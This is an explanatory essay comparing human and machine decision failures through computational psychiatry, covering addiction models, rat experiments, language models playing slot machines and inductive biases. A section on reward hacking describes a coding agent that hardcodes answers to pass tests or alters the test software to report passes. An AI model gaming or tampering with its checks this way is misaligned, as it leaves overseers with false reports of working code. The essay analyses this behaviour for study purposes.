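# Which Human Failings Machines Share: Human and Artificial Failure Modes Compared in Computational Terms

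## Why a human failing might also appear in a machine

Computational psychiatry describes mental disorders as breakdowns in how a brain learns, predicts and chooses. Its practitioners describe, usually in mathematics, the problem a person faces and a procedure a brain could use to solve it, then look for where the procedure goes wrong. This approach does not require a living decision-maker, and in 2020 Eric Schulz and Peter Dayan, two researchers in Tübingen, applied it to artificial ones.

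In *Computational Psychiatry for Computers*, Schulz and Dayan (2020) argued that many human failings should extend to machines. People have to act in a changing world that they know only in part, and working out the best long-run action in such a world takes more computation than any real system can perform. Every real system therefore relies on approximations and rules of thumb, each of which fails in some situations. This difficulty comes from the problem itself, so a machine that takes on the same problem faces it too. Schulz and Dayan limited their conclusion to failings that can be described as faults of computation, and to complex systems that act in the same environments as people.

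The other half of their claim, made in a parenthesis, is that machines "evidently escape" some flaws: severe limits on processing speed and memory, fatigue, boredom and ageing. They gave no argument for this, and in 2020 it hardly seemed to need one. They had in mind machines that recognised objects and speech, controlled equipment or traded shares. ChatGPT came out two years later, and the closest example in their article is Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it and became offensive.

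Schulz and Dayan also set aside emotions and dealt only with a patient's bad decisions, on the grounds that scientists still dispute the status of emotion even in animals. On these terms, boredom means a pattern of behaviour, such as abandoning a repetitive task that still yields rewards, whether or not anything feels bored.

They did not think machines did better overall. Brains keep working after losing many of their parts, while machines tend to be fragile. Some control programs act less as uncertainty rises, which is prudent until they stop acting altogether and so stop learning. Trading programs have withdrawn from the market this way just as prices began to swing, which made the swings worse. Because a computer acts quickly and in many places, its mistakes spread further than a person's before anyone notices.

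### The machines in question

Most of the machines discussed here are neural networks, which are programs made of very many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable number called a weight. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than a programmer. It feeds the network examples, measures how far each output is from the target, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

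In reinforcement learning the learner has no right answer to copy, only a reward. It acts, receives a number, and comes to favour actions that bring high numbers. In the simplest form, which Adams, Huys and Roiser (2015) describe in *Computational Psychiatry*, the learner keeps an estimate of what each situation is worth and corrects it after every experience:

new estimate = old estimate + ε × (reward received − reward expected)

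Here ε is a fraction that sets the speed of learning, and the term in brackets is the prediction error. A learner that expects 5, receives 0 and uses an ε of 0.1 lowers its estimate to 4.5. The full version also counts the value of the situation that comes next. Researchers have proposed that bursts of activity in the brain's dopamine neurons carry this prediction error. In this case the proposed procedure is the same in people and machines, which is one reason to take the comparison between them seriously.

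A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next word in a large part of all published text. They usually then train it further, often by rewarding answers that people approve of, to produce a chatbot. Its answers can draw on information in its weights, which are set in training, and in its context, which is the text in front of it, such as instructions, documents and the conversation so far. The context window is the most text the model can take into account at once. A new conversation starts with an empty context and the same weights. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, so that it uses more computation on the question.

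An agent acts over many steps, and its earlier actions affect the situations it faces later. Some agents are language models with tools for running code or searching the web. Others learned entirely by trial and error and have never processed language. This difference matters a great deal when deciding where a failing comes from.

### Problem, procedure and material

David Marr, who studied vision, proposed in 1982 three levels for describing any system that processes information. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, and the implementation level is the physical material that carries out the procedure. For a traveller, the problem might be to find the shortest route. One procedure compares every route on the map, and another takes whichever road points most nearly towards the destination. Either procedure could be implemented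 in neurons or in silicon.

The levels constrain each other. Adams and colleagues point out that some calculations are too laborious for neurons to do exactly, so the brain has to approximate them, and the resulting errors are clues to which approximation it uses. The traveller who follows the most promising road will sometimes end up at a river without a bridge, and an observer who sees this learns something about how the traveller chooses.

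Schulz and Dayan claimed that people and machines that match at the upper two levels, with the same problem and similar procedures, should fail in similar ways, whatever they are made of. They expected people and machines to diverge at the level of material, but allowed that a fault at one level can cause failures at another. Addictive drugs, for example, act on the brain's chemistry and so disturb its reward signal, which changes what a person pursues.

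Machines should be free of a human failing because of what they are made of only if the failing comes from the human material. Their list of failings that machines escape appears to rest on facts about that material, such as that neurons are slow and that bodies tire and wear out. Boredom is a doubtful case. Any decision-maker may do well to leave a task from which it no longer learns anything, and if boredom serves that purpose in people, a machine could have a counterpart to it. Whether the failing comes from the material is an open question for each item on the list, and the word "evidently" does not settle it.

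### How to choose well

Calling a decision a failure requires a standard of success. Schulz and Dayan took their standard from Bayesian decision theory, which combines beliefs about the world with a measure of how good each outcome would be.

The beliefs come first. The decision-maker starts with a prior, the probability it gives to each possible state of the world before it looks. It then makes an observation and asks how probable that observation would be in each state, which is the likelihood. Bayes' theorem combines the two into a posterior, the updated belief:

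P(state | observation) = P(observation | state) × P(state) / P(observation)

Moutoussis, Story and Dolan (2015) give an example of this in *The computational psychiatry of reward*. A man thinks he is equally likely to be worthy or worthless. He also believes that worthless people are rejected and worthy people are appreciated. When a journal rejects his paper, he concludes that he is worthless. The conclusion follows with certainty from his rule, but the rule is wrong. If he accepted that even worthy authors have four in five papers rejected, the rejection would raise his estimate of the probability that he is worthless only from 50 per cent to about 56 per cent.

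Beliefs alone do not pick an action. For that the decision-maker needs a utility, a number for how good each outcome is, and the rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility:

best action = the action *a* that maximises Σ P(*s* | *o*) × U(*a*, *s*)

To score an action, an agent multiplies the action's utility in each possible state *s* of the world by the probability of that state given the observation *o*, then adds up the results. It chooses the action with the highest total. When actions have future effects, the utility has to cover all of them, and the sum soon becomes too large for anyone to work out.

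### Three ways to get it wrong

*Decision-Theoretic Psychiatry* (Huys, Guitart-Masip and colleagues, 2015) sorts decision failures by their origin. A failure can come from how the task is framed, from the history the environment has supplied, or from the mental processes that work on the task. Schulz and Dayan call these the wrong problem, the wrong environment and the wrong solution.

For example, suppose a forager chooses each day between two patches of ground. The safe patch always yields 4 units of food. The risky patch yields 10 or 0 with equal probability, so its expected yield is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If only the amount of food matters, the forager should choose the risky patch.

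Suppose first that the forager cares only about not coming home with nothing, so that any yield above zero has a utility of 1 and an empty day has a utility of 0. The safe patch then has an expected utility of 1 and the risky patch 0.5. The forager stays with the safe patch for good and collects, on average, one unit a day less than it would from the risky patch. Its beliefs and arithmetic are accurate, but it is solving the wrong problem. Calling the problem wrong is a judgement, though, because it would be the right one for an animal that dies after a single empty day.

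Suppose the forager now has the proper goal, but the chance of a good day at the risky patch falls to 30 per cent. The expected yield there drops to 3, but the forager still believes the chance is 50 per cent, so it keeps visiting and again loses a unit a day on average. This is a case of the wrong environment, because the belief was right where the forager acquired it. Each visit at least provides evidence that could correct the mistake. A forager that learned to avoid the risky patch when yields were poor is worse off if conditions improve, because it stays away and never discovers the change. Schulz and Dayan thought traps of this kind particularly harmful.

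In the remaining case, the wrong solution, the forager's goal and belief are both correct, but it has no time to calculate the risky patch's average yield. Instead it imagines one visit there and compares the result with the 4 units it would get by staying. Half the time it imagines 10 and goes, and half the time it imagines 0 and stays, so it averages 4.5 units when it could have averaged 5 by always going. If it imagined a hundred visits and took their average, it would choose correctly about 97 times in 100, but with a hundred times the effort.

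Schulz and Dayan gave real and hypothetical examples of each kind of failure. An anxious person who puts avoiding catastrophe above everything else resembles the "paperclip maximizer", Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns the earth into paperclips because it was told to make as many as possible. In one experiment, chicks ran towards a cup of food that retreated at twice their speed, though it would have come to them if they had walked away. Software trained to compare sentences classified one sentence as contradicting another merely because it contained an extra word, since the extra word in its training examples had mostly been "not". As an example of the wrong solution, they described people who stop thinking early to save time and so reach biased conclusions, and they argued that artificial agents face the same formal problem.

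This evidence about machines is uneven. The sentence software provides a measured result, but the paperclip machine is a thought experiment. The 2020 article also mentions a network that supposedly learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead of finding tanks, a story it describes as possibly apocryphal. The article argues mainly by reasoning about what any decision-maker must face. That reasoning gives good grounds to expect shared failings, but it cannot establish that a particular machine has a particular failing.

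### Why behaviour is not enough

Someone who watches the forager go to the safe patch every day cannot tell whether anything has gone wrong, or what. The forager may dread a day without food. It may equally believe that the risky patch yields food less than 40 per cent of the time, which would make the safe patch the better choice given that belief.

The difficulty is general because, as Moutoussis and colleagues note, any pattern of behaviour is optimal under some set of costs. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* uses the complete class theorem from statistics to make a similar point about beliefs. For any behaviour, there is some prior belief that would justify it, so sound inference from a bad starting point can produce pathological conduct. The inference itself may also break down, and *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* cites dementia and drug-induced psychosis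 as likely cases. But an observer needs more than a record of choices to tell whether someone's inference is faulty. Moutoussis and colleagues imagine a person who presses two buttons equally often, although one delivers a piece of jellied eel four times in ten and the other six times in ten. The person may be unable to work out the frequencies or may not care for eel.

We can tell the foragers apart by changing the conditions and watching again. If the good yield of the risky patch rises from 10 to 100, the forager that believes it has a 30 per cent chance of that yield now expects 30 units and switches to the risky patch. The forager that dreads an empty day stays where it is, because the chance of an empty day hasn't changed. The hasty forager still chooses the risky patch half the time, and improves only when it has longer to think. Applying the same method to machines is the main way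 to find out whether they resemble people in more than behaviour.

### Shared, inherited or merely similar

Suppose that people and a chatbot, given the forager's choice, both take the safe patch too often. The failure may have a shared cause if both judge from too few imagined outcomes because imagining more would take time. The chatbot's preference may instead be an inherited failure, learned from human writing in which people often prefer a sure gain, or from human raters who liked cautious advice. Or the resemblance may be only on the surface, if the chatbot favours whichever option comes first in the question and the experimenter always put the safe patch first.

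Inheritance needs particular care because it can look very much like a shared cause. A language model is trained to predict what people write, including their mistakes, so a model that reproduces a human error is doing what it was trained to do.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026) examine this problem at length in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (This is Marc-André Schulz, not the Eric Schulz of the 2020 article.) They discuss an experiment in which Ben-Zion and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4 a standard twenty-item anxiety questionnaire. With no text beforehand, GPT-4 scored in the range that indicates little or no anxiety in a person. After reading about an ambush or a car accident, it scored in the high-anxiety range, and a relaxation text then partly lowered the score. An anxious person's scores might well rise and fall in the same way, but GPT-4 could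 have produced all of its scores by continuing the story plausibly, because it had learned from textbooks, questionnaires and first-person accounts that describe how people respond to trauma and relaxation.

Schulz and Scheuber contrast this with learned helplessness in rats. A rat that has received shocks it could not escape will later fail to escape shocks that it could. Written descriptions of helplessness cannot explain the rat's behaviour.

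They ask for three kinds of evidence before anyone treats a machine's state as a guide to a human disorder. The experimenter must show that the machine's history caused the change, ideally by comparing the machine with an otherwise identical copy without that history. This is easier than in medicine, because patients can't be copied. The experimenter must also rule out explanations that involve no human process, such as extrapolation from the training text. Finally, the result must fit one theory of the human process better than its rivals. They applied these standards to 43 published studies. Most had compared the machine with a copy, but none had ruled out extrapolation from training text. Three had tested a psychiatric theory against rivals, all without a conclusive result. The audit covers only psychiatric claims, which are a narrower field than decision errors in general, but it shows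 how much of the evidence so far is only a resemblance between machines and humans.

The most direct way to check whether a machine inherited a failing from human text is to look for the same failing in a machine that never learned from such text. If an agent that learned only by trial and error shows it too, people's descriptions of the failing cannot be the source. How the failing arose also matters. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes agents whose designers adjusted internal settings, called "pathological knobs", and then compared the resulting behaviour with clinical tests. Such work can show that a disturbance is enough to produce a particular behaviour, but not that the disturbance would arise in a machine nobody had adjusted.

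Researchers can compare versions of a language model before and after training on human approval, or versions that learned from different text. A failing that appears or disappears depending on the training material is probably inherited from it. Researchers can also vary the suspected cause, such as the time available or the number of similar items to remember. If the failing then grows and shrinks in both people and machines, a shared cause is more likely. Changing something that should make no difference, such as the order of the options, shows that many resemblances are superficial.

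Whether people seem to have learned the same fear can depend on how they are tested. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment in which Olsson and Phelps taught people to fear a face in one of three ways. Some received a shock after seeing the face, some watched another person receive one, and some were only told that a shock would follow. When the face was plainly visible, all three groups showed the same skin response. When it appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, only those who had received a shock or watched someone receive one still responded.

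The categories can overlap. A language model might have learned a human shortcut from text and also need a shortcut for independent reasons. Removing one cause would then leave part of the failing in place.

### The charge of anthropomorphism

One could object that words like "anxious", "bored" or "forgetful" project human nature onto software. The risk is real, and language models increase it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to the fact that language usually comes from people, so readers take fluent text as a sign of beliefs, feelings and intentions. Researchers can make this mistake too. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) warns of an "ascription fallacy", which is inferring a human-like mechanism from human-level performance. Its main example is Centaur, a language model trained to predict, trial by trial, how people respond in psychological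 experiments. Centaur predicts behaviour well across many tasks, but that doesn't show how it arrives at its predictions.

In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) find striking parallels between the false statements of chatbots and the false memories of certain patients. Both chatbots and patients fill gaps with something coherent, but the researchers limit the similarity to observable behaviour and call the underlying mechanisms fundamentally different. They also compare dopamine, which influences how readily a brain takes noise for a signal, with a language model's temperature, a setting that governs how far its choice of words strays from the most probable. Either can increase errors. But temperature is a single number, whereas dopamine acts through several types of receptor in different parts of the brain, and de Boer and colleagues describe the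 analogy as "functional rather than mechanistic".

That leaves much of the idea of a shared cause intact. De Boer and colleagues also hold that brain and program both draw inferences under uncertainty, and that both go wrong when expectation outweighs evidence. In Marr's terms, they find a common problem but different procedures and materials. Schulz and Dayan's argument requires the common problem and, for some failings, a similar procedure, but it doesn't require silicon to resemble neurons. De Boer and colleagues rule out inferring similar machinery from similar behaviour alone. Anyone who claims a shared cause has to identify the difficulty that people and machines share and show that it causes the failing in both.

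*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the opposite of anthropomorphism, which the primatologist Frans de Waal called anthropodenial, the refusal to recognise a capacity because it does not take a human form. The book distinguishes competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. A language model may fail a test of whether it can follow another person's false belief only because it cannot answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it distinguishes the belief from the truth. Human volunteers also often get instructions and practice trials that the model does not. A machine that fails under worse conditions than people had may therefore have no special weakness, and test conditions may also hide a weakness in a machine that passes.

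*LLMorphism* (2026) uses that term for the reverse of anthropomorphism, the biased belief that human thought works like a language model. Both beliefs infer similar mechanisms from similar output, but the fact that a person invents a memory does not show that they are predicting the next word.

Finally, De Boer and colleagues regard the parallels as provisional and dependent on the model, since developers keep adding features that earlier systems lacked, including intermediate reasoning, access to outside sources and stored notes about the user. A human failing found in a 2023 chatbot may be gone from its successors, and a finding that chatbots lack a particular failing can go out of date just as quickly.

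## Pursuing the wrong goal: addiction and reward hacking

An animal or a machine that learns from reward has no direct access to the purpose of the reward. Eating keeps an animal alive, and designers give a program points to get some job done, but the learner responds to the taste or the points. Pursuing the reward usually serves its purpose, but when it stops doing so, the learner goes on pursuing the reward.

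Schulz and Dayan thought that addictive drugs cause some of the same problems as a badly chosen objective, because the drugs hijack the brain's reward signal. Other effects of the drugs worsen these problems. How similar the two cases are depends on where in the learning process each goes wrong.

### How a prediction error trains a learner

The full version of the learning rule given earlier is called temporal-difference learning. Its prediction error also counts what comes next:

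δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the value of the present situation s, the total future reward the learner expects from it. The learner receives a reward r as it moves to a new situation s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things went better than expected, and the learner raises V(s) by ε × δ.

Suppose a tone always comes before a light, and the light before a food pellet worth 1, with γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.1. The first pellet is unexpected, so δ is 1 and the light's value rises to 0.1. On the next round, δ is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 when the light follows the tone, so the tone gains a little value too. After many rounds, the light is worth 1 and the tone 0.9. Every error is then zero and learning stops.

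Dopamine neurons behave much like this. As Redish (2021) recounts in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, Wolfram Schultz's team found that these cells fire in a burst at a surprising reward, but after training they fire at the cue instead. In 1996, Read Montague and colleagues recognised this pattern as δ, a number that computer scientists' programs already calculated to train machines.

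This signal is different from pleasure. When a soda machine delivers the can a buyer expected, δ is zero, but the buyer still enjoys the drink. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson separated the signal from pleasure in rats by watching the animals' faces for signs of liking and disgust. Changing the rats' dopamine affected how hard they pursued a reward but not their expressions, while changing their opioid signals did affect their expressions. So a machine can share a fault in this kind of learning without enjoying anything.

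### A surge that learning cannot cancel

Cocaine raises dopamine directly, whether or not anything surprising has happened. In 2004 the neuroscientist A. David Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, built a model of addiction on this fact. He added a surge D to the prediction error and did not let the error fall below it:

δ = max( r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D )

With an ordinary reward, D is zero and learning proceeds as before, except that δ can no longer go negative in this short form of the equation. With a drug, δ is always at least D, however accurately the learner predicts the reward. If ε is 0.1 and D is 0.5, each dose adds at least 0.05 to the value of the cue that precedes it, so that value rises by at least 5 units in 100 trials. The table compares a natural reward of 1 with a drug that provides the same reward plus the surge. The last column shows what would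 happen if the surge only added to the error and the error could still fall to zero.

| Trials | Natural reward | Drug, error never below D | Drug, error free to fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 50.5 | 1.5 |

The floor under the error therefore causes the runaway growth. Without the floor, the learner would treat the drug as a reward of 1.5 and settle at that value.

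Redish used a much smaller surge in his simulations, one-fortieth of the ordinary reward. His simulated user at first took the drug because it was rewarding, and with experience became harder to tempt away from it. Raising the price reduced drug use, but only about half as steeply as it reduced the pursuit of natural rewards. Redish concluded that offering rewards for abstinence should work best early, before the drug's value grows too large.

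He did not believe that values in the brain grow without limit. When he made dopamine 1 per cent less effective with each dose, the values stayed finite and the simulated behaviour remained similar. His model also left out tolerance and withdrawal. He took it to show that addiction could in principle develop without any change in the brain's sensitivity to dopamine.

### What the rats did

The model makes the distinctive prediction that an effect called blocking should not occur with drugs. If a rat has learned that a tone means food, and a light then comes on together with the tone, the rat learns little about the light, because the tone already predicts the food and there is no error to learn from. With a drug instead of food, there should always be an error, so the rat should learn about the light as well.

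Panlilio and colleagues tried this with cocaine in 2007, and their rats showed blocking, contrary to the prediction. In 2010, Marks and colleagues trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Under Redish's model, the remaining lever should have kept gaining value, since even a small dose brings a surge, but the results did not fit that prediction either.

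Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, suspected that cocaine was the wrong drug to test. Cocaine keeps dopamine from being cleared but inhibits the firing of dopamine neurons, whereas nicotine increases their bursts. They trained 134 male rats with either food or nicotine, then let them press a lever that switched on the second cue. A rat that had learned nothing about the cue would press that lever about half the time.

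Rats trained with food showed blocking. Rats that already had a good predictor of food gave the lever 59 per cent of their presses, compared with 69 per cent for rats that did not. Rats trained with nicotine showed no sign of blocking, with figures of 57 and 55 per cent. But neither nicotine group reliably gave the lever more than half of its presses. These rats may have barely learned about the second cue even without a competing one, which would have left little learning to block. The difference between food and nicotine also fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.08).

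Jaffe and colleagues then looked at the seven rats that had responded most strongly to the first nicotine cue. These rats made 74 per cent of their presses for the second cue, compared with 91 per cent for the first. The drop was not statistically significant, but with seven animals only a very large drop would have been. Redish describes the strong responders as showing blocking for food and none for nicotine, "exactly as predicted", but no rat in this experiment received both food and nicotine.

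He draws a broader lesson from the failed predictions. Most laboratory animals that take a drug stop when getting it requires too much effort or brings too much punishment, and only a minority continue, much as most people who try drugs do not become addicted. The surge theory might therefore apply only to that minority. Seven rats are weak evidence for this, though, and it would narrow the theory to the effect of drugs on some users.

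Even the evidence that rats overvalue cocaine depends on the test. When each dose requires more lever presses than the last, rats work harder for cocaine than for water sweetened with saccharin. When they can choose between the two, most take the sweet water. Redish suggests that different decision systems control the rats' behavior in the two tests. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* offers the simpler explanation that cocaine, a stimulant, makes rats press more. When the experimenters imposed a ten-minute wait after each dose, long enough for the stimulation to wear off, the rats worked about as hard for cocaine as for sweet water.

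### Ten weak points

*A unified framework for addiction* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008) describes a brain with three systems. One plans by predicting the consequences of actions (model-based choice), another acts from habit (model-free choice), and a third recognises the kind of situation. Redish and colleagues identify ten vulnerabilities in this arrangement that could lead to addiction, more than Redish had proposed earlier.

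A drug can disrupt the body's self-regulation by pushing the body out of balance or by shifting the level it tries to maintain. A drug can also imitate the brain's signals of pleasure. The planning system may overvalue an outcome or search wrongly through the possible actions and results, and the recognition system may misclassify a situation. The habit system can overvalue an action, or the balance between planning and habit can be wrong. The person may also discount the future too fast or learn at an altered rate.

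These faults produce different kinds of addiction. Someone who robs a shop to pay for drugs is planning, and so is a teenager who smokes because he wrongly expects it to make him attractive. Redish therefore calls addiction a symptom with many possible causes, and thinks treatment should depend on the cause.

Discounting shows how a person can sincerely intend to stop and then fail to. People and animals value a delayed reward at roughly its size divided by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. If k is 1 per day, a reward of 50 that is ten days away is worth about 4.5, and a reward of 100 that arrives three days after it is worth about 7.1, so the person prefers to wait for the larger one. When the smaller reward is available immediately, it is worth 50 and the larger one only 25, so the preference reverses. In a reply to the list, *Vulnerabilities to addiction must have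 their impact through the common currency* (2008) argues that discount curves of this shape can by themselves account for temporary preferences, sudden craving and seemingly automatic habits.

A standard reinforcement learner multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor, γ, for every step of delay. This can make it short-sighted, but its preference between two rewards never reverses merely because one of them is near. Except for the two that require a body to keep in balance, the other faults on the list could also occur in a machine, since any system that values outcomes can misjudge them.

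### Cheating the measure and changing it

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured objective in a way the designers did not intend. Suppose a coding agent has to write a program that sorts lists, and earns a point for each of twenty tests the program passes. It could write a program that recognises the twenty test lists and prints stored answers. That program would pass every test but fail on any other list. Developers have caught coding agents using similar tricks.

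The agent might instead leave the program broken and alter the testing software so that it reports twenty passes. This is reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward. Adding a twenty-first test would expose the stored answers, but it wouldn't expose the tampering if the altered software passes every test.

Saccharin and cocaine gave the rats a version of each failure. Sweetness normally signals sugar, but saccharin provides the taste without the energy. Like the stored answers, it scores well on a measure that is working normally. Cocaine acts on the measure itself, so it resembles tampering.

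Even tampering does not produce the persistent prediction error that drives Redish's model. An agent that changes its score from 1 to 100 has changed the reward, r. Its predictions rise to match the new reward, the error returns to zero, and the value levels off at 100. The agent keeps tampering because no other action yields as much reward, so escalation isn't needed to explain the behavior. Reproducing the drug's effect would require corrupting the prediction error, δ, which the training program calculates after the reward arrives and which the agent normally cannot reach.

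A reward hacker is closer to the addict described by the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy in 1988. Their "rational" addict weighs costs and benefits correctly, given what he wants and how heavily he discounts the future. Redish contrasted his own theory with theirs because the two predict different responses to price. In his model, users become less sensitive to cost as they gain experience. One could run the same comparison on a machine. An ordinary reward learner that is still learning and sometimes tries the honest method should eventually stop cheating if the penalty is larger than the gain, however long it has cheated.

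A language model in use is usually no longer learning in this sense, because its weights are fixed. It may carry a trick from training into every later task, but using the trick again does not strengthen it. Each dose of a drug, by contrast, changes the user's brain and so affects the decision about whether to take another.

In both people and machines, success on the signal replaces success at the goal. The failure has a shared cause at the computational level, because any learner that must rely on a stand-in for its goal is exposed to it. But the faulty part can differ. In reward hacking, the learning works as it should and the measure is poor, while in Redish's model of addiction, the drug corrupts the learning itself.

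### Language models at the slot machine

The 2004 model has trouble explaining gambling addiction because gambling involves no drug, and the review *Disordered gambling* notes that the model seems to give drugs a unique power to addict. In 2007 Redish and colleagues proposed a different mechanism for gambling. Their simulated agents treated a win as evidence that the game was valuable, but often treated a loss as a sign that they had been in a different situation, so losses did little to lower the value they assigned to the game. These agents were especially susceptible to near misses and surprising wins, and real problem gamblers have often had a large win in their past.

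Human text cannot be the source of the failing in these simulated agents, but their designers built in the mechanism that produced it.

The evidence from language models has the opposite weakness. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 each to play a slot machine that won 30 per cent of the time and paid three times the stake. A $10 bet returned $9 on average, so the best policy was not to play. In half of the 64 conditions every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose any amount from $5 to $100. The prompts also varied between conditions. Some gave the odds, for example, or invited the model to set a target. Each model played 50 games per condition.

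The models went bankrupt in at most 3.1 per cent of games when bets were fixed, and in 5 to 72 per cent, depending on the model, when they chose their own bets. After a single loss, models choosing their own bets increased the share of their remaining money that they bet by 58 per cent on average. With fixed bets, that share rose by 10 per cent, but only because the same $10 was now part of a smaller sum.

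Larger bets ruin a player faster, so Lee and colleagues ran another test with three of the models. One group had to bet the maximum every round, and the other could bet any amount up to it. The group with the choice still went bankrupt more often, by 7 to 45 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, for example, tended to place many moderate bets and lose its money gradually.

Lee and colleagues then tested which kind of freedom in betting mattered, using LLaMA-3.1-8B. The model went bankrupt in 2 per cent of games when the experimenters set a stake of $70, 5 per cent when it chose a stake once and had to keep it, and 85 per cent when it could choose again every round. They conclude that the damage comes from choosing a new stake after a loss, which is when human gamblers chase their losses. Some of the difference may be arithmetic, however, because a player who loses $70 out of $100 cannot cover the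 same stake again, while one who can switch to smaller bets can play on until the money is gone.

In a second game, which offered a safe exit and three losing gambles, asking the models to set their own targets also raised the bankruptcy rate, from about 19 to 36 per cent. The models raised their targets during play in nearly half of those games, compared with 11 to 17 per cent of games without the request. Telling them to maximise the reward had no such effect.

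Whether this counts as addiction depends on the definition. Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" to describe choices that match clinical signs, such as loss of control over bets and chasing losses. They do not claim that the models crave anything. Addiction also develops over a history of use. These models' weights did not change as they played, so the escalation within a game was a response to that game's text and had no lasting effect on the model.

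Imitation is still a possible explanation. Lee and colleagues showed the models an example game in which a player raised the stakes, and this increased bankruptcy in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule. They infer that imitation explains little, but the experiment tested only whether a model copies an example it is shown. The models also learned from a vast amount of human writing, including stories of gamblers who double their bets to recover their losses, and a prompt about a slot machine and a target may be enough to trigger that pattern.

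The evidence from inside the models also doesn't settle whether they learned to chase losses from people or do so for some other reason. Lee and colleagues compared the internal activity of two models in rounds with high and low bets, then added the difference to the activity during play. This changed how much the models wagered, more clearly in one than in the other. Something inside the models therefore influences the size of a bet, but it could be there under either explanation. Comparing models trained with and without text about gambling would be a better test. For now, the behaviour measurably resembles that of human gamblers and is a likely candidate for an inherited failure.

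### Tolerance, withdrawal and craving

Tolerance develops because brain cells adjust when a drug floods their receptors, so the user needs more of it for the same effect. One family of theories puts this adjustment at the centre of addiction. In these theories, the body maintains a certain internal level and counteracts the drug's push away from it. When the drug wears off, the correction remains and makes the user miserable. The user then takes the drug partly to escape that misery, and with repeated use the level itself may shift.

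Nothing in the equation for δ corresponds to this. A standard reinforcement learner has no internal quantity to keep steady, so it doesn't adapt to a high score or suffer when the score is taken away. If its reward stops, its prediction errors turn negative, it lowers its estimate and, if it learns well, it tries something else. Some learners repeat the old action for a time, but they do so out of habit. A designer could build a machine that keeps an internal quantity steady, and it might then show something like tolerance and withdrawal. Present reward hackers show neither, mainly because their design gives them nothing to regulate rather than because they run on silicon.

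It is less clear whether a machine could crave. Moutoussis and colleagues point out that craving is one of the eleven criteria for a substance use disorder in DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, and insist that psychiatry has to take the patient's experience of it seriously. Craving also has a computational side. A person always craves something in particular, so some researchers argue that craving depends on the ability to imagine an outcome and value it highly. A machine that plans could do this, but we could not tell from its betting record whether it felt an urge. Redish notes that even in people, craving and relapse can each occur without the other.

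Many addicts also want to stop. *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2012) explains this conflict with a model in which the brain decides at several levels, from abstract judgements down to habits. The drug distorts the learning signal as it passes down the levels, so the habits come to favour the drug while the abstract judgement still rates it low. A machine with such layers could develop the same conflict. The coding agent that stores twenty answers can go wrong without one, because training a single set of values on a poor measure is enough to cause the failure.

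## Old habits in a changed environment

Schulz and Dayan class some failures as cases of the wrong environment. The learner's goal and reward can both be sound, but it expects the world to work as it did when it learned. They trace these failures to inductive biases, the assumptions that let a learner generalise from little data. These assumptions can come from evolution, a designer or the learner's own experience.

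### Why a learner needs assumptions

Suppose an animal has to learn which berries are safe to eat, and berries differ in ten yes-or-no features, such as whether they are red or soft. That makes 1,024 possible kinds of berry. If any rule at all could separate the safe kinds from the poisonous ones, the animal could taste twenty kinds and still learn nothing about the other 1,004. For each untasted kind, exactly half of the rules that fit the animal's experience would make it safe and half would make it poisonous.

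Now suppose the animal assumes that a single feature determines whether a berry is safe. Only twenty rules remain, two for each feature, and eight berries picked at random will identify the right one more than nine times in ten. Nearly all of this gain comes from the assumption. If safety depends on two features together, the animal will never find the rule, however many berries it eats. If it learns that red means safe and then moves to an island where red means poisonous, it will arrive confident that red berries are safe, a belief that is now dangerous.

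Animals and people rely heavily on biases of this kind and so learn fast. Schulz and Dayan thought that many machine-learning methods of 2020 started from nearly a blank slate and therefore needed a great deal of data. Such methods still acquire biases through training. Some algorithms train on many related tasks to learn what those tasks have in common. They then learn new tasks of the same sort quickly but, like the berry-eater, are vulnerable when a task is of a different sort.

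### The chick and the retreating cup

Chicks that chased a retreating food cup show how persistent a built-in response can be. In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) put forty hungry chicks, a few days old, one at a time in a straight alley where a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For half the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did, so they could reach it only by walking away from it. For the other half, it moved half as far as they did, so they could catch it by walking further than usual.

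Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with one minute per trial to reach the food. When only the cup moved, the chicks in the reversed alley succeeded in 35 per cent of trials, against 99 per cent for the others. When all the visible surroundings moved with the cup, the success rates were 22 and 94 per cent. Hershberger then switched the motor off, and the chicks from the reversed alley reached the food almost every time, so they had no general difficulty with walking to a cup.

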